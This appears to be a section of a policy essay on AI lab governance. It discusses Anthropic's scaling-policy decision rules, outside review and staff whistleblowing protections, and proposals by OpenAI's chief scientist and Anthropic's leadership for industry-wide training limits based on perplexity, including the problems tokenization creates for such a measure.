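Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The policy does not specify what happens if they disagree. The Long-Term Benefit Trust exerts most of its influence through the board, because Anthropic designed it to elect a majority of the directors over time. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, but Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the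 trustees' consent.

Anthropic requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that could dramatically speed up research and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their criticism, usually within 30 days. But Anthropic chooses the reviewers, and they may finish after the decision is made. A review completed before the decision would be more useful, and Anthropic says it may require that later.

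Staff often know about a problem before anyone else. Anthropic lets its staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. None of these protections gives anyone a veto. The Challenger case suggests another protection that might help, a rule that any objection from technical staff must reach whoever makes the final decision. GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public case of a release being cancelled after concerns from staff.

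Fixing the criteria in advance helps only if the company cannot relax them at the last moment. A company could prevent this by applying a weaker rule only to models whose training starts after it publishes the change. Under that policy, Anthropic's 2025 change to its security standard would not have applied to Opus 4.

### Limits for every developer

A limit that bound all the developers would remove the fear of stopping alone. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct tokens in a text of *n* tokens the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its log-perplexity is

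−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*.

A lower score means better predictions. A score of 0.69 means a model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to promise not to cross a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki acknowledged publishing the scores would help OpenAI's competitors.

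Loss per token is hard to use as a shared measure because developers' models split text differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. For example, two models might predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,040. A model that divides the passage into 1,300 tokens scores 0.80, while one that divides it into 1,600 scores 0.65 and appears to have crossed a limit of 0.70. Developers could avoid this by measuring loss per character on the same text, but they would have to agree on the text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

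Anthropic replied on 4 December. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan objected that each company measures perplexity on its own private code, and that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. He gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's own index of ability because of training after pretraining. This is a good argument against using perplexity alone. Pachocki's proposal allows for "other measurements", but he has not specified them.

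Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin notes that their version does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. Altman had earlier said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do, which is hard to reconcile with the exception in OpenAI's framework.

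Amodei proposes that the law block companies from training or deploying models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and that government agencies or testers they license do mandatory tests. He also suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Neither his proposal nor OpenAI's has yet stopped a model, and no developer has agreed to a specific limit or to the monitoring result that would allow it to go further.
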